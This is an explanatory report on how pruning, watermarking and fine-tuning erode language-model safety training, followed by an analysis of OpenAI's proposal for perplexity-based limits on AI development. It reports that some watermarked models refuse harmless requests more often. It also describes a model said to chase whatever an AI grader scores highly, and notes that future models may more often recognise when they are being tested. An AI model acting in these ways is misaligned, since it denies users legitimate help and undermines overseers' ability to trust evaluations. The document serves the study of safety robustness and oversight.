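Besides quantising a model, developers can compress it by pruning, which removes some of its parameters. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a pruning experiment from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). Changing one particular 3 percent of a model's parameters made its safety behaviour collapse, whereas changing a random 3 percent had a negligible effect. The result shows that safety can depend on a small part of a model. It doesn't show that compression usually damages safety, because ordinary compression doesn't target those parameters.

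A perplexity test could easily miss such damage. Developers reasonably treat a rise of less than 5 percent in a 4-bit model's perplexity as a success, and a 5 percent rise adds about 49,000 nats to the total loss on a million tokens. That is roughly a hundred times what the lost refusals added in the earlier million-token example.

### Watermarks can change what a model refuses

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) tests two watermarking schemes. The first, KGW, uses the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary pseudorandomly into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes green ones more likely. A program can detect the watermark by counting green tokens. In the paper's examples, a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and the scheme multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4.

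The colours are unrelated to meaning, but they can still affect safety. Suppose that a model's first token determines whether it refuses a harmful request, and that it refuses 99 percent of the time. If the compliant token is green and the refusing one is red, the chance of compliance rises from 1 to 6.9 percent. It falls to 0.14 percent if the colours are reversed, and doesn't change if both tokens have the same colour. Averaged over random colourings, the model complies 2 percent of the time, twice as often as before, because a 1 percent chance can fall by at most one percentage point but can rise by much more. The same calculation applies to rare, unnecessary refusals of harmless requests.

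The second scheme, Gumbel, replaces the random numbers used to sample tokens with pseudorandom ones computed from a secret key and the preceding tokens. This leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible keys.

The researchers applied both schemes to tuned models including Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They used 3,819 prompts to test safety, 680 harmless prompts to test for unnecessary refusals (such as a question about how to kill a Python process), and TruthfulQA to test truthfulness. Both watermarks made all four models less truthful, KGW more so. Their effect on safety depended on the model:

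| Model and watermark | Change in unnecessary refusals | Effect on unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, KGW | −7.0% | +1.2% |
| Qwen2-7B, Gumbel | −9.1% | +3.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini, KGW | +14.2% | Fewer |
| Phi-3-Mini, Gumbel | +43.5% | Fewer |

Phi-3-Mini looked safer because it had become more likely to refuse any request. Llama became less likely to refuse: when asked how to get a credit card in a dog's name, the ordinary version replied that this was highly unlikely to work, but the version with KGW began listing the requirements.

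Gumbel's effect on behaviour is surprising, since it preserves the model's probabilities on average. One possible reason is that a real system uses a single key. The pseudorandom numbers depend only on the key and the last few tokens, and a chat template often puts the same tokens before every reply. The first token of every reply would then get the same numbers, which could push all the replies towards refusal or all of them away from it.

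### Choosing the most predictable reply

A developer could try to repair the damage by generating several watermarked replies and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity. Verma and colleagues compared this with what they call Alignment Resampling, in which a reward model selects the reply.

Selecting candidates by perplexity did not improve reward for the 8-billion-parameter Llama with KGW, and improved it very little with Gumbel. Adding more candidates didn't help. On Qwen2.5-14B the gains were modest and soon levelled off. Truthfulness did not improve, and with Gumbel three of the four smaller models still gave more unsafe replies than without a watermark. Selecting by reward model instead, with four candidates, returned truthfulness to its original level or higher in all four models. Unsafe replies also became less common, and the watermark remained about as easy to detect.

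The paper's mathematics helps to explain the difference. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the watermark lowers the average reward by ε, then choosing the highest-reward reply out of n changes the average, relative to the model without a watermark, by at least

σ × √(ln n / (π ln 2)) − ε

With two candidates the first term is 0.56σ, enough to offset a watermark that lowers the reward by half a standard deviation. The bound assumes that the developer selects by the reward itself. If the developer selects by another measure that is jointly normal with the reward, with correlation ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by ρ. The table compares selection by reward with selection by a measure that has a correlation of 0.1 with reward, an illustrative value for a weak relationship.

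| Candidates | Gain when selecting by reward | Gain when selecting by the weak measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.06σ |
| 4 | 1.03σ | 0.10σ |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 0.18σ |

Perplexity did little better than choosing at random. This makes sense, because a fluent reply can be harmful or false, and Verma and colleagues describe the correlation between perplexity and alignment as weak. At a correlation of 0.1, selecting by perplexity would take about two million candidates to recover half a standard deviation in alignment.

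Part of the evidence is circular, because choosing replies with high reward is bound to raise the average reward. The separate measurements of truthfulness and safety are more convincing, and a second reward model gave similar results. The amount of damage also depends on the sampling temperature. The experiments mostly used a temperature of 1, while products often use about 0.7. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the damage was appreciable only above 0.6.

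### Losing safety through unrelated training

Springer and colleagues took two small models that had already been tuned and fine-tuned them further on several datasets. They trained either all of each model's parameters or only a small set of added ones, a method called LoRA. They then sent the models 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard safety benchmark, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

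| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of chats | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

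Training on a hundred mathematics problems raised the Qwen model's harmfulness score most of the way to the level it reached after training on openly harmful examples. The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but the Llama model's scores did not rise after LoRA training on chat summaries or mathematics. Benign training can therefore make a model much less safe, but doesn't always.

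The two advice datasets show a different problem, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect. LoRA fine-tuning on risky financial advice made the Llama model almost as willing to help with AdvBench's harmful requests as fine-tuning on openly harmful examples did. Springer and colleagues call the advice datasets "seemingly benign", but the data consists of bad advice, so the mathematics problems are better evidence that harmless data can cause harm.

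The paper's main results show a change in behaviour, but they don't include perplexity on ordinary text, so we can't tell from them whether perplexity would have revealed the change. The perplexity of the models' replies would also have been useful, since judges can mistake incoherent replies from narrowly tuned models for unsafe ones.

The paper's theory does use a close relative of perplexity. It defines the loss of alignment as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal replies y to relevant requests x:

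loss of alignment = average of [ln π₀(y|x) − ln π(y|x)]

Here π₀ is the model before fine-tuning and π the model afterwards. This is the rise in log-loss on good safety replies, summed over each reply instead of averaged over its tokens. If the original model matches the ideal replies exactly, it equals the KL divergence from the original model to the new one. For a small change Δθ in the parameters, it is approximately

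½ × Δθᵀ F Δθ

The matrix F describes how strongly changes in each direction affect the model's predictions on those requests. Springer and colleagues argue that even if only a few directions matter much, training on mathematics can move the model along them. Its first steps may avoid these directions, as a random direction in a space with billions of dimensions almost certainly would, but the curvature of the mathematics loss can then bend its path towards them. Under their assumptions, movement in those directions grows at least with the square of training time, and the loss of alignment with the fourth power. Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by about 16.

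This result covers only early training, and the main experiments test whether a model's parameter changes overlap with the sensitive directions rather than testing the growth rate. After full fine-tuning, the overlap separated most of the harmful datasets from the benign ones, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship.

The theory also gives a reason why perplexity on web pages might not reflect a loss of safety. Predictions on web pages have their own matrix F, and a parameter change can have a small effect through that matrix but a large effect through the other.

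### Stock refusals and later forgetting

Developers can make perplexity more targeted by measuring it on the safety examples themselves. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that models forget refusals easily because so many refusals are stock phrases. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". Among its replies to ordinary requests, the most common five-word opening appeared only about 1 percent of the time.

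A stock refusal may be very unlikely under a base model, and unlikely tokens produce the largest gradients in training. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01 and 0.2 for one with a probability of 0.8. In a test on Llama-3-8B, a fixed refusal had a loss of 6.74 and a gradient of size 58.6. An unrelated fixed sentence had similar values (7.09 and 54.4), while replies written to fit each request had much lower ones (1.23 and 7.3).

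The model also learned the fixed refusal and the unrelated sentence equally fast, reproducing both almost perfectly within about 100 steps. The researchers conclude that it had learned to recite a string whenever a request looked harmful, and that later training can easily overwrite such a habit. A reply that explains what is wrong with the particular request draws more on abilities the model already has.

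To test this, they trained three base models on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, varying only the replies to the harmful requests. Some versions learned stock refusals, and some learned the usual replies of an existing tuned model. Others learned explanatory replies, which the researchers produced by asking a tuned model to analyse why each request was harmful (a method called NEST). They then trained every version on 10,000 more harmless examples. The perplexities come from the original base models.

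| Base model and safety replies | Perplexity | Harmful replies, before → after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, stock refusals | 5.43 | 49.3% → 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, usual replies | 2.37 | 46.5% → 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, explanations | 2.52 | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B, stock refusals | 30.0 | 23.9% → 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B, usual replies | 7.39 | 18.3% → 73.2% |
| Mistral-7B, explanations | 2.78 | 10.5% → 70.1% |
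| Llama-3-8B, stock refusals | 38.4 | 41.9% → 79.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, usual replies | 6.54 | 37.7% → 68.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, explanations | 3.58 | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Training on explanations gave the lowest rate of harmful replies at both stages with every model, but it did not always protect best against forgetting. On Qwen2.5-7B, further training raised the rate by 30 percentage points in the version trained on explanations and by 26 in the version trained on stock refusals. The version trained on explanations still ended up safer because its rate had started much lower. After the further training, all nine versions gave harmful replies to more than half of the requests.

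### What the correlation measures

Zhang and colleagues compared nine kinds of safety reply for each model and found correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 between perplexity and the rise in average harm score during further training. When they pooled the models, the correlation was only 0.28, which accounts for about 8 percent of the variation. Reducing perplexity below about 3 brought little further benefit. They recommend perplexity as a way to screen safety examples that takes little compute, but warn against using it in place of safety tests.

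These correlations concern how much more harmful a model became, not how harmful it ended up. The harm score only goes up to 5, so a model that is already harmful has little room to get worse. One version of Llama-3-8B scored 3.98 before the further training and 4.13 afterwards. Because the increase was small, the model counts as having retained its safety extremely well, even though it was already harmful. Its safety replies also had a low perplexity of 3.59, so including this model strengthens the correlation.

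The paper's averages for the nine versions of each model are enough to calculate how much this matters.

| Base model | Perplexity and rise in harm | Initial harm and rise in harm | Perplexity and final harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | −0.89 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | −0.54 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | −0.88 | 0.11 |

For Qwen and Llama, the initial harm score is more closely related to the rise than perplexity is. Some of that relationship is automatic, because the rise is the final score minus the initial one. But a developer choosing safety examples presumably cares most about the final score, and perplexity is almost unrelated to it for Llama. With only nine points per model, all of these correlations are imprecise.

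It's also unclear which text the perplexities were measured on. The paper's introduction refers to the tuned model's replies to safety prompts, while its results section refers to the replies used for training. The values vary between repeated training runs, as we would expect if the tuned models wrote the replies. Training replies would have the same perplexity every time unless the researchers drew a new set for each run, as they may have done with the stock refusals. The difference matters because a developer can score training replies before training the model, but can score the model's own replies only afterwards.

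Length may also contribute. Explanations for Llama-3-8B averaged 117 words, and a long reply can have a low perplexity even if it opens with a very unlikely token. If the first token has a loss of 8 nats and each later token has a loss of 0.5, perplexity is 3.5 for a 10-token reply and 1.7 for a 150-token reply.

Another experiment in the paper provides cleaner evidence. The researchers sampled 50 replies per prompt from Alpaca-7B, a tuned version of LLaMA, and kept those that a separate model rated as safe. They then used different rules to pick the preferred reply for DPO, always from the same safe replies.

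| Safe reply chosen | Harmful replies after DPO | After further harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 14.8% | 58.6% |
| Random | 11.9% | 61.0% |
| Highest perplexity | 12.9% | 65.8% |

The lowest-perplexity replies gave the worst safety at first but the best later. Their advantage over random choice was only about 2 percentage points, so avoiding very unlikely replies seems to matter more than finding the most likely ones. The researchers note that they did not separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of length and variety.

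### Safety examples in the model's own words

If familiar wording helps a model learn safe behaviour without disturbing its other abilities, the model itself could write the training examples. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tried this with reasoning models, which can become less safe during the training that improves their reasoning. They gave a frozen copy of the model harmful prompts, each with an added instruction to refuse because the prompt was harmful. The copy wrote out its reasoning and a reply, and they discarded any result that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe. They then trained the model on the remaining examples so that it learned to refuse without the instruction. The training data also included the copy's answers to harmless prompts, which it answered as usual.

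The reason for using the model's own replies is a property of KL divergence. Suppose that the filter accepts a share α of the replies the model p would naturally give to a prompt. Let p⁺ be the distribution of those accepted replies, and r any other distribution that contains only acceptable replies. Then

KL(r‖p) = −ln α + KL(r‖p⁺)

The first term is the minimum change needed to exclude unsafe replies, which is 1.61 nats per reply if the filter accepts 20 percent. The second term is zero only if r is the same as p⁺, so the model's own accepted replies require the smallest possible change, and a teacher that writes differently requires a larger one. The added instruction also moves the replies away from p⁺, so ThinkSafe is guaranteed to stay closer to the original model than a teacher does only if this shift is small enough.

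On Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's safety data had a perplexity of 1.55 under the original model, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples built with a larger teacher. Some of this gap probably comes from sampling, because ThinkSafe generated the Qwen data at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens. In the earlier three-token example, text sampled at a temperature of 0.5 has a perplexity of 1.62 under the original model, compared with 2.23 for ordinary samples. Low perplexity can reflect less varied text as well as a closer match to the model.

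The table shows how the two sets of examples affected safety and reasoning. Harmful replies are averaged over three benchmarks, and the reasoning score over four.

| Model and training data | Harmful replies | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 46.6% | 1.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, STAR-1 | 30.6% | 10.8% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe | 22.5% | 2.0% | 64.4% |
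| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, original | 52.0% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1 | 14.1% | 12.0% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, ThinkSafe | 24.9% | 1.6% | 67.6% |

On the DeepSeek model, the teacher's data reduced harmful replies more but also damaged reasoning more and caused more unnecessary refusals. On the other six models, ThinkSafe did better than STAR-1 on the paper's overall safety average. Perplexity is only one difference between the two, which also use different prompts and amounts of data. Llama Guard 3 both filtered ThinkSafe's examples and judged the harmful replies in the final tests, which may have favoured ThinkSafe.

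Training a model on replies it was already likely to produce is not enough by itself to make it safer. Lee and colleagues also sampled replies without the added instruction, and kept a prompt only if all five sampled replies were safe. Training Qwen3-8B on these examples raised the paper's safety average, where lower is better, from 19.6 to 21.3 percent, while ThinkSafe reduced it to 4.5 percent. The five-reply test mostly kept prompts that the model already handled well, because a prompt it answers safely half the time has only a 3 percent chance of passing, compared with 77 percent for one it answers safely 95 percent of the time.

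## Could perplexity set a shared limit on AI development?

Perplexity could help set a shared limit, but not alone, because a developer could keep its base models within an agreed perplexity limit and still make its tuned models far more capable. OpenAI proposes perplexity as a measure of capability, not safety, so before going past the limit, developers would have to show by other means that they can understand and monitor their models.

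### What OpenAI proposed

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the proposal on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post on the company's website. He argues that pretraining, the initial training on text, creates a model's abilities, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draw them out. If so, loss on held-out text should remain informative as models improve, whereas benchmarks quickly stop being useful. Most modern benchmarks would make little sense for GPT-2, and GPT-4 had largely saturated those used in GPT-2's day.

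The post gives log-perplexities on held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. The perplexities in the table are calculated from these values, assuming they are in nats, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Model that began resolving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | "Groundbreaking results" in mathematics |
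| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current ways of auditing alignment to work less well on such models, partly because the models will more often recognise when they are being tested. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate these models and, by the time anyone first uses one, to look for flaws in its safety case (the argument that it is safe).

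Pachocki also proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The industry would then agree on the next limit. He didn't say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect, as The Straits Times noted in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

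The urgency comes from a possible feedback loop. AI systems already help to design new models, and Pachocki thinks that as soon as 2027 they could produce so many advances in pretraining so quickly that work on alignment and monitoring couldn't keep up.

The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models is falling much faster than it used to. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the values for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 would take about five or six months at the faster rate and around three years at the slower one. The faster rate is based on less than a year of models, so it may not last. Pachocki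 attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation.

GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the newest models, shows why he asks for separate evidence of alignment. OpenAI released it in November, and Multiplayer.it's *OpenAI propone dei limiti per l'IA, prima che diventi troppo potente* (2026) gives its log-perplexity as about 0.76. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found that the model solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted, and that it tended to pursue whatever an AI grader would score highly. He called it "pretty misaligned". This is one reviewer's judgement, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

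### Comparing developers

Pachocki acknowledges that developers' perplexity values are hard to compare because they use different test sets and train on different mixtures of data. Microsoft soon provided one fair comparison, since its models use the same tokenizer as OpenAI's and OpenAI had given Microsoft permission to use its test set. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model on that test set. He placed it in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which Multiplayer.it gives about 0.83.

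Suleyman called this access a special case. He suggested that developers with different tokenizers might have to report bits per byte and would also need other test sets.

The choice of unit matters more for a limit than for an ordinary comparison, because a developer close to the limit would want a high loss instead of the usual low one. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.76 per token. An equally good model whose tokenizer needed 10 percent fewer tokens for the same text would have a log-perplexity of 0.84. A minimum of 0.80 would forbid the first model and allow the second, although both would have the same bits per byte.

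OpenAI's codebase would also be a poor test for the whole industry. A company that trains on similar code would get a lower loss than an equally capable rival that doesn't. Pachocki says he reported these values because OpenAI relies on them most, and he accepts that the choice of data is a problem. For instance, predicting code is a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. He suggests that general text would allow a fairer comparison with modern models. Developers would then have to agree on the mixture of text.

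### Where to put the limit

Pachocki also admits that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. Across base models of very different sizes, loss is closely related to test scores. But to set a limit, developers would need to know roughly what capabilities appear at a particular value, and there is little evidence that they do. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand that these capabilities would appear at these levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the chart.

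In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but doubts that it shows lower perplexity caused them. Almost everything about AI models has improved over time, so any two measures of progress will be correlated. OpenAI may also have improved its later training between one model and the next, and Pachocki's account doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of lower perplexity.

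A limit could still make sense as a precaution. Developers could agree to improve monitoring before building a model at 0.70 without knowing exactly what it could do. But they would have no strong reason to choose 0.70 over 0.72, and each company would have an incentive to argue for a value just beyond its next model.

A series of limits is even harder to plan because nobody knows the floor, which is the entropy of OpenAI's test code. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the remaining loss a better model could remove. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. The table shows how the same two improvements look under three assumed floors.

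| Assumed floor | Removable loss eliminated from 0.91 to 0.76 | Removable loss eliminated from 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 25% | 17% |
| 0.50 | 37% | 31% |
| 0.60 | 48% | 50% |

If the floor is 0.30, the step from 0.76 to 0.68 is clearly smaller than the step from GPT-4 to 0.76. If the floor is 0.60, the two steps are about equal, even though the step from 0.76 to 0.68 is only about half as long in nats. Equally spaced limits could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability. Even if developers knew the floor, they wouldn't know how to space the limits, because it's also uncertain how ability depends on removable loss.

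### Is the acceleration real?

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and says OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out data is small.

A small test set alone probably wouldn't produce such a large change. All the models read the same text, so much of the random error cancels when we compare two of them. Suppose the difference between two models' losses on a token has a standard deviation of 1 nat. With 10,000 independent tokens, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.01 nats, far less than the drop of 0.15 from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76. Neighbouring tokens in code aren't independent, so the real error would be larger, but it would have to be many times larger to explain the drop.

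Systematic errors are harder to dismiss. If OpenAI put more code in its recent training data, loss on code would fall faster than loss on other text. The training data might also include later versions of files in the test set, or other code by the same programmers. Any of these would make the acceleration partly specific to this test. Results on several kinds of recent text would help show whether the acceleration is general.

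In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Sebastian Raschka takes the chart as evidence for the more modest claim that pretraining is still producing better models. That claim could be true even if the sevenfold acceleration were exaggerated.

### Getting around the limit with later training

The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit is that perplexity does not reflect gains made after pretraining. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models drastically more capable without reducing their perplexity.

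If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly below GPT-4's log-perplexity, OpenAI might still have been able to build something like GPT-5.2. According to Mowshowitz, the chart shows little difference between the two models, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. At METR's average rate for those years, perplexity would have fallen by only about 6 percent. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

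The flat stretch may be partly misleading, however. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose GPT-4 had a total loss of 91 nats on 100 tokens of code, and the new tokenizer splits the same code into 95 tokens. A later model with a log-perplexity of 0.88 would have a total loss of 83.6 nats, which is 8 percent lower than GPT-4's, even though its log-perplexity would be only 3 percent lower. Pretraining could therefore have improved more than the chart shows.

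Pachocki's view of training supports the limit. If later training only draws out abilities that the base model already has, a limit on base models also limits what their tuned versions can eventually do. GPT-4 could already reason usefully step by step, and he says this led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. But that ceiling, if it exists, may be very high. OpenAI was still making large gains years after it reached GPT-4's perplexity, and nobody knew in 2023 how far those gains would go.

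Reinforcement learning is the most obvious way for a developer to make a model more capable while keeping to the limit. Even gains as large as those in the Alibaba experiments with Qwen2.5-32B would not count towards a limit on the base model's perplexity. Developers could also let a model use more computation on each answer, or generate many answers and select the best.

A developer could also get around the limit by changing the training data. They could add material on hacking and leave out other text, so that the model became better at hacking while its average loss on a general test set stayed the same. A limit meant to catch dangerous skills would therefore need test text for each skill, as well as a general test set.

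A developer might even blur what counts as the base model. Pachocki admits that progress in algorithms can make the boundary between training phases less clear. Tuning usually raises perplexity on human text, so a developer who mixed demonstrations and rewards into pretraining could end up with a very capable model with fairly high perplexity.

This is why the proposal's words "and other measurements" are important. To catch gains from later training, an agreement would also have to cover what the tuned models can do, and perhaps how much computation developers spend on tuning them. It would then need some of the capability tests, even though their short useful life was a reason for choosing perplexity.

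### How others responded

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. He said a discussion about perplexity could further the aims of the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety that six technology companies signed in September 2026.

Cotra welcomed the data and hoped other companies would publish theirs. She called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes for pacing AI development. Another METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, wasn't sure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computation. A limit on perplexity would account for those gains if they came from pretraining, while a limit on computation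 would not.

Mowshowitz also supports publication. He thinks perplexity misses at least half of the picture, but he doesn't mind if companies' perplexity values aren't comparable at first, because the trend within each company's models is already useful. On 30 November he was still calling on Anthropic and Google to release theirs. The PYMNTS article *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* mentions a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. This apparently refers to January work by Veličković and colleagues, not a reply from Google to the proposal.

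Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have legal reasons to stay silent. The company had recently sold shares to the public, and he notes that it was in a quiet period until 14 December, during which securities law restricted what it could say. If it published an important measurement in that period, investors could ask why its prospectus had left it out. He adds that Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capability but hasn't named a specific alternative.

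Governments have said little about the idea. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the first Reuters report mentioned no response from regulators or other AI companies. The Straits Times expected Democratic gains in the midterm elections to increase pressure for AI rules in the United States, but President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development.

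### Who would check the figures?

Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who would verify that a developer had respected the limit or reached the milestone. Self-reporting would be weak evidence, since a developer near the limit would gain by overstating its model's perplexity. An outside auditor would need to run the test on the actual base model, using an agreed context length and tokenizer-independent units.

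The auditor would also need test text that the developer hadn't seen. OpenAI can't publish its test set, because it consists of company code and other developers could then train their models on it. Sharing it privately, as OpenAI did with Microsoft, requires trust that close competitors may not have. An independent body could instead hold text from several companies and run every model on it inside a secure facility, so that developers never saw the text and the body never took the models away.

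Fresh public text, like the recent samples that Tan and colleagues used, would remove much of the need for secrecy. But each new collection would be easier or harder to predict than the last, so a fixed limit would be stricter on some collections than on others. The auditor could solve this by also testing an older reference model on the same text and setting the limit relative to its score. If the limit were 10 percent below the reference model's loss, a reference score of 0.50 bits per byte on one collection would give a limit of 0.45, and a score of 0.55 on the next would give 0.495. The auditor would have to exclude text written by AI, which some models would predict unusually well.

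A limit on development would have to cover unreleased models too. OpenAI's chart includes an internal model that Mowshowitz places well beyond GPT-6.2, so an auditor who tested only products would learn too late that a model had passed the limit. Because loss falls gradually during pretraining, an auditor with access to training records could see a model approaching the limit and ask the developer to stop. The auditor would still have to be sure the developer had disclosed every large training run.

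The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would accept a limit. Their base models would be the easiest to check, because anyone could measure their perplexity. But once the parameters were public, nobody could control how much capability other people added through further training.
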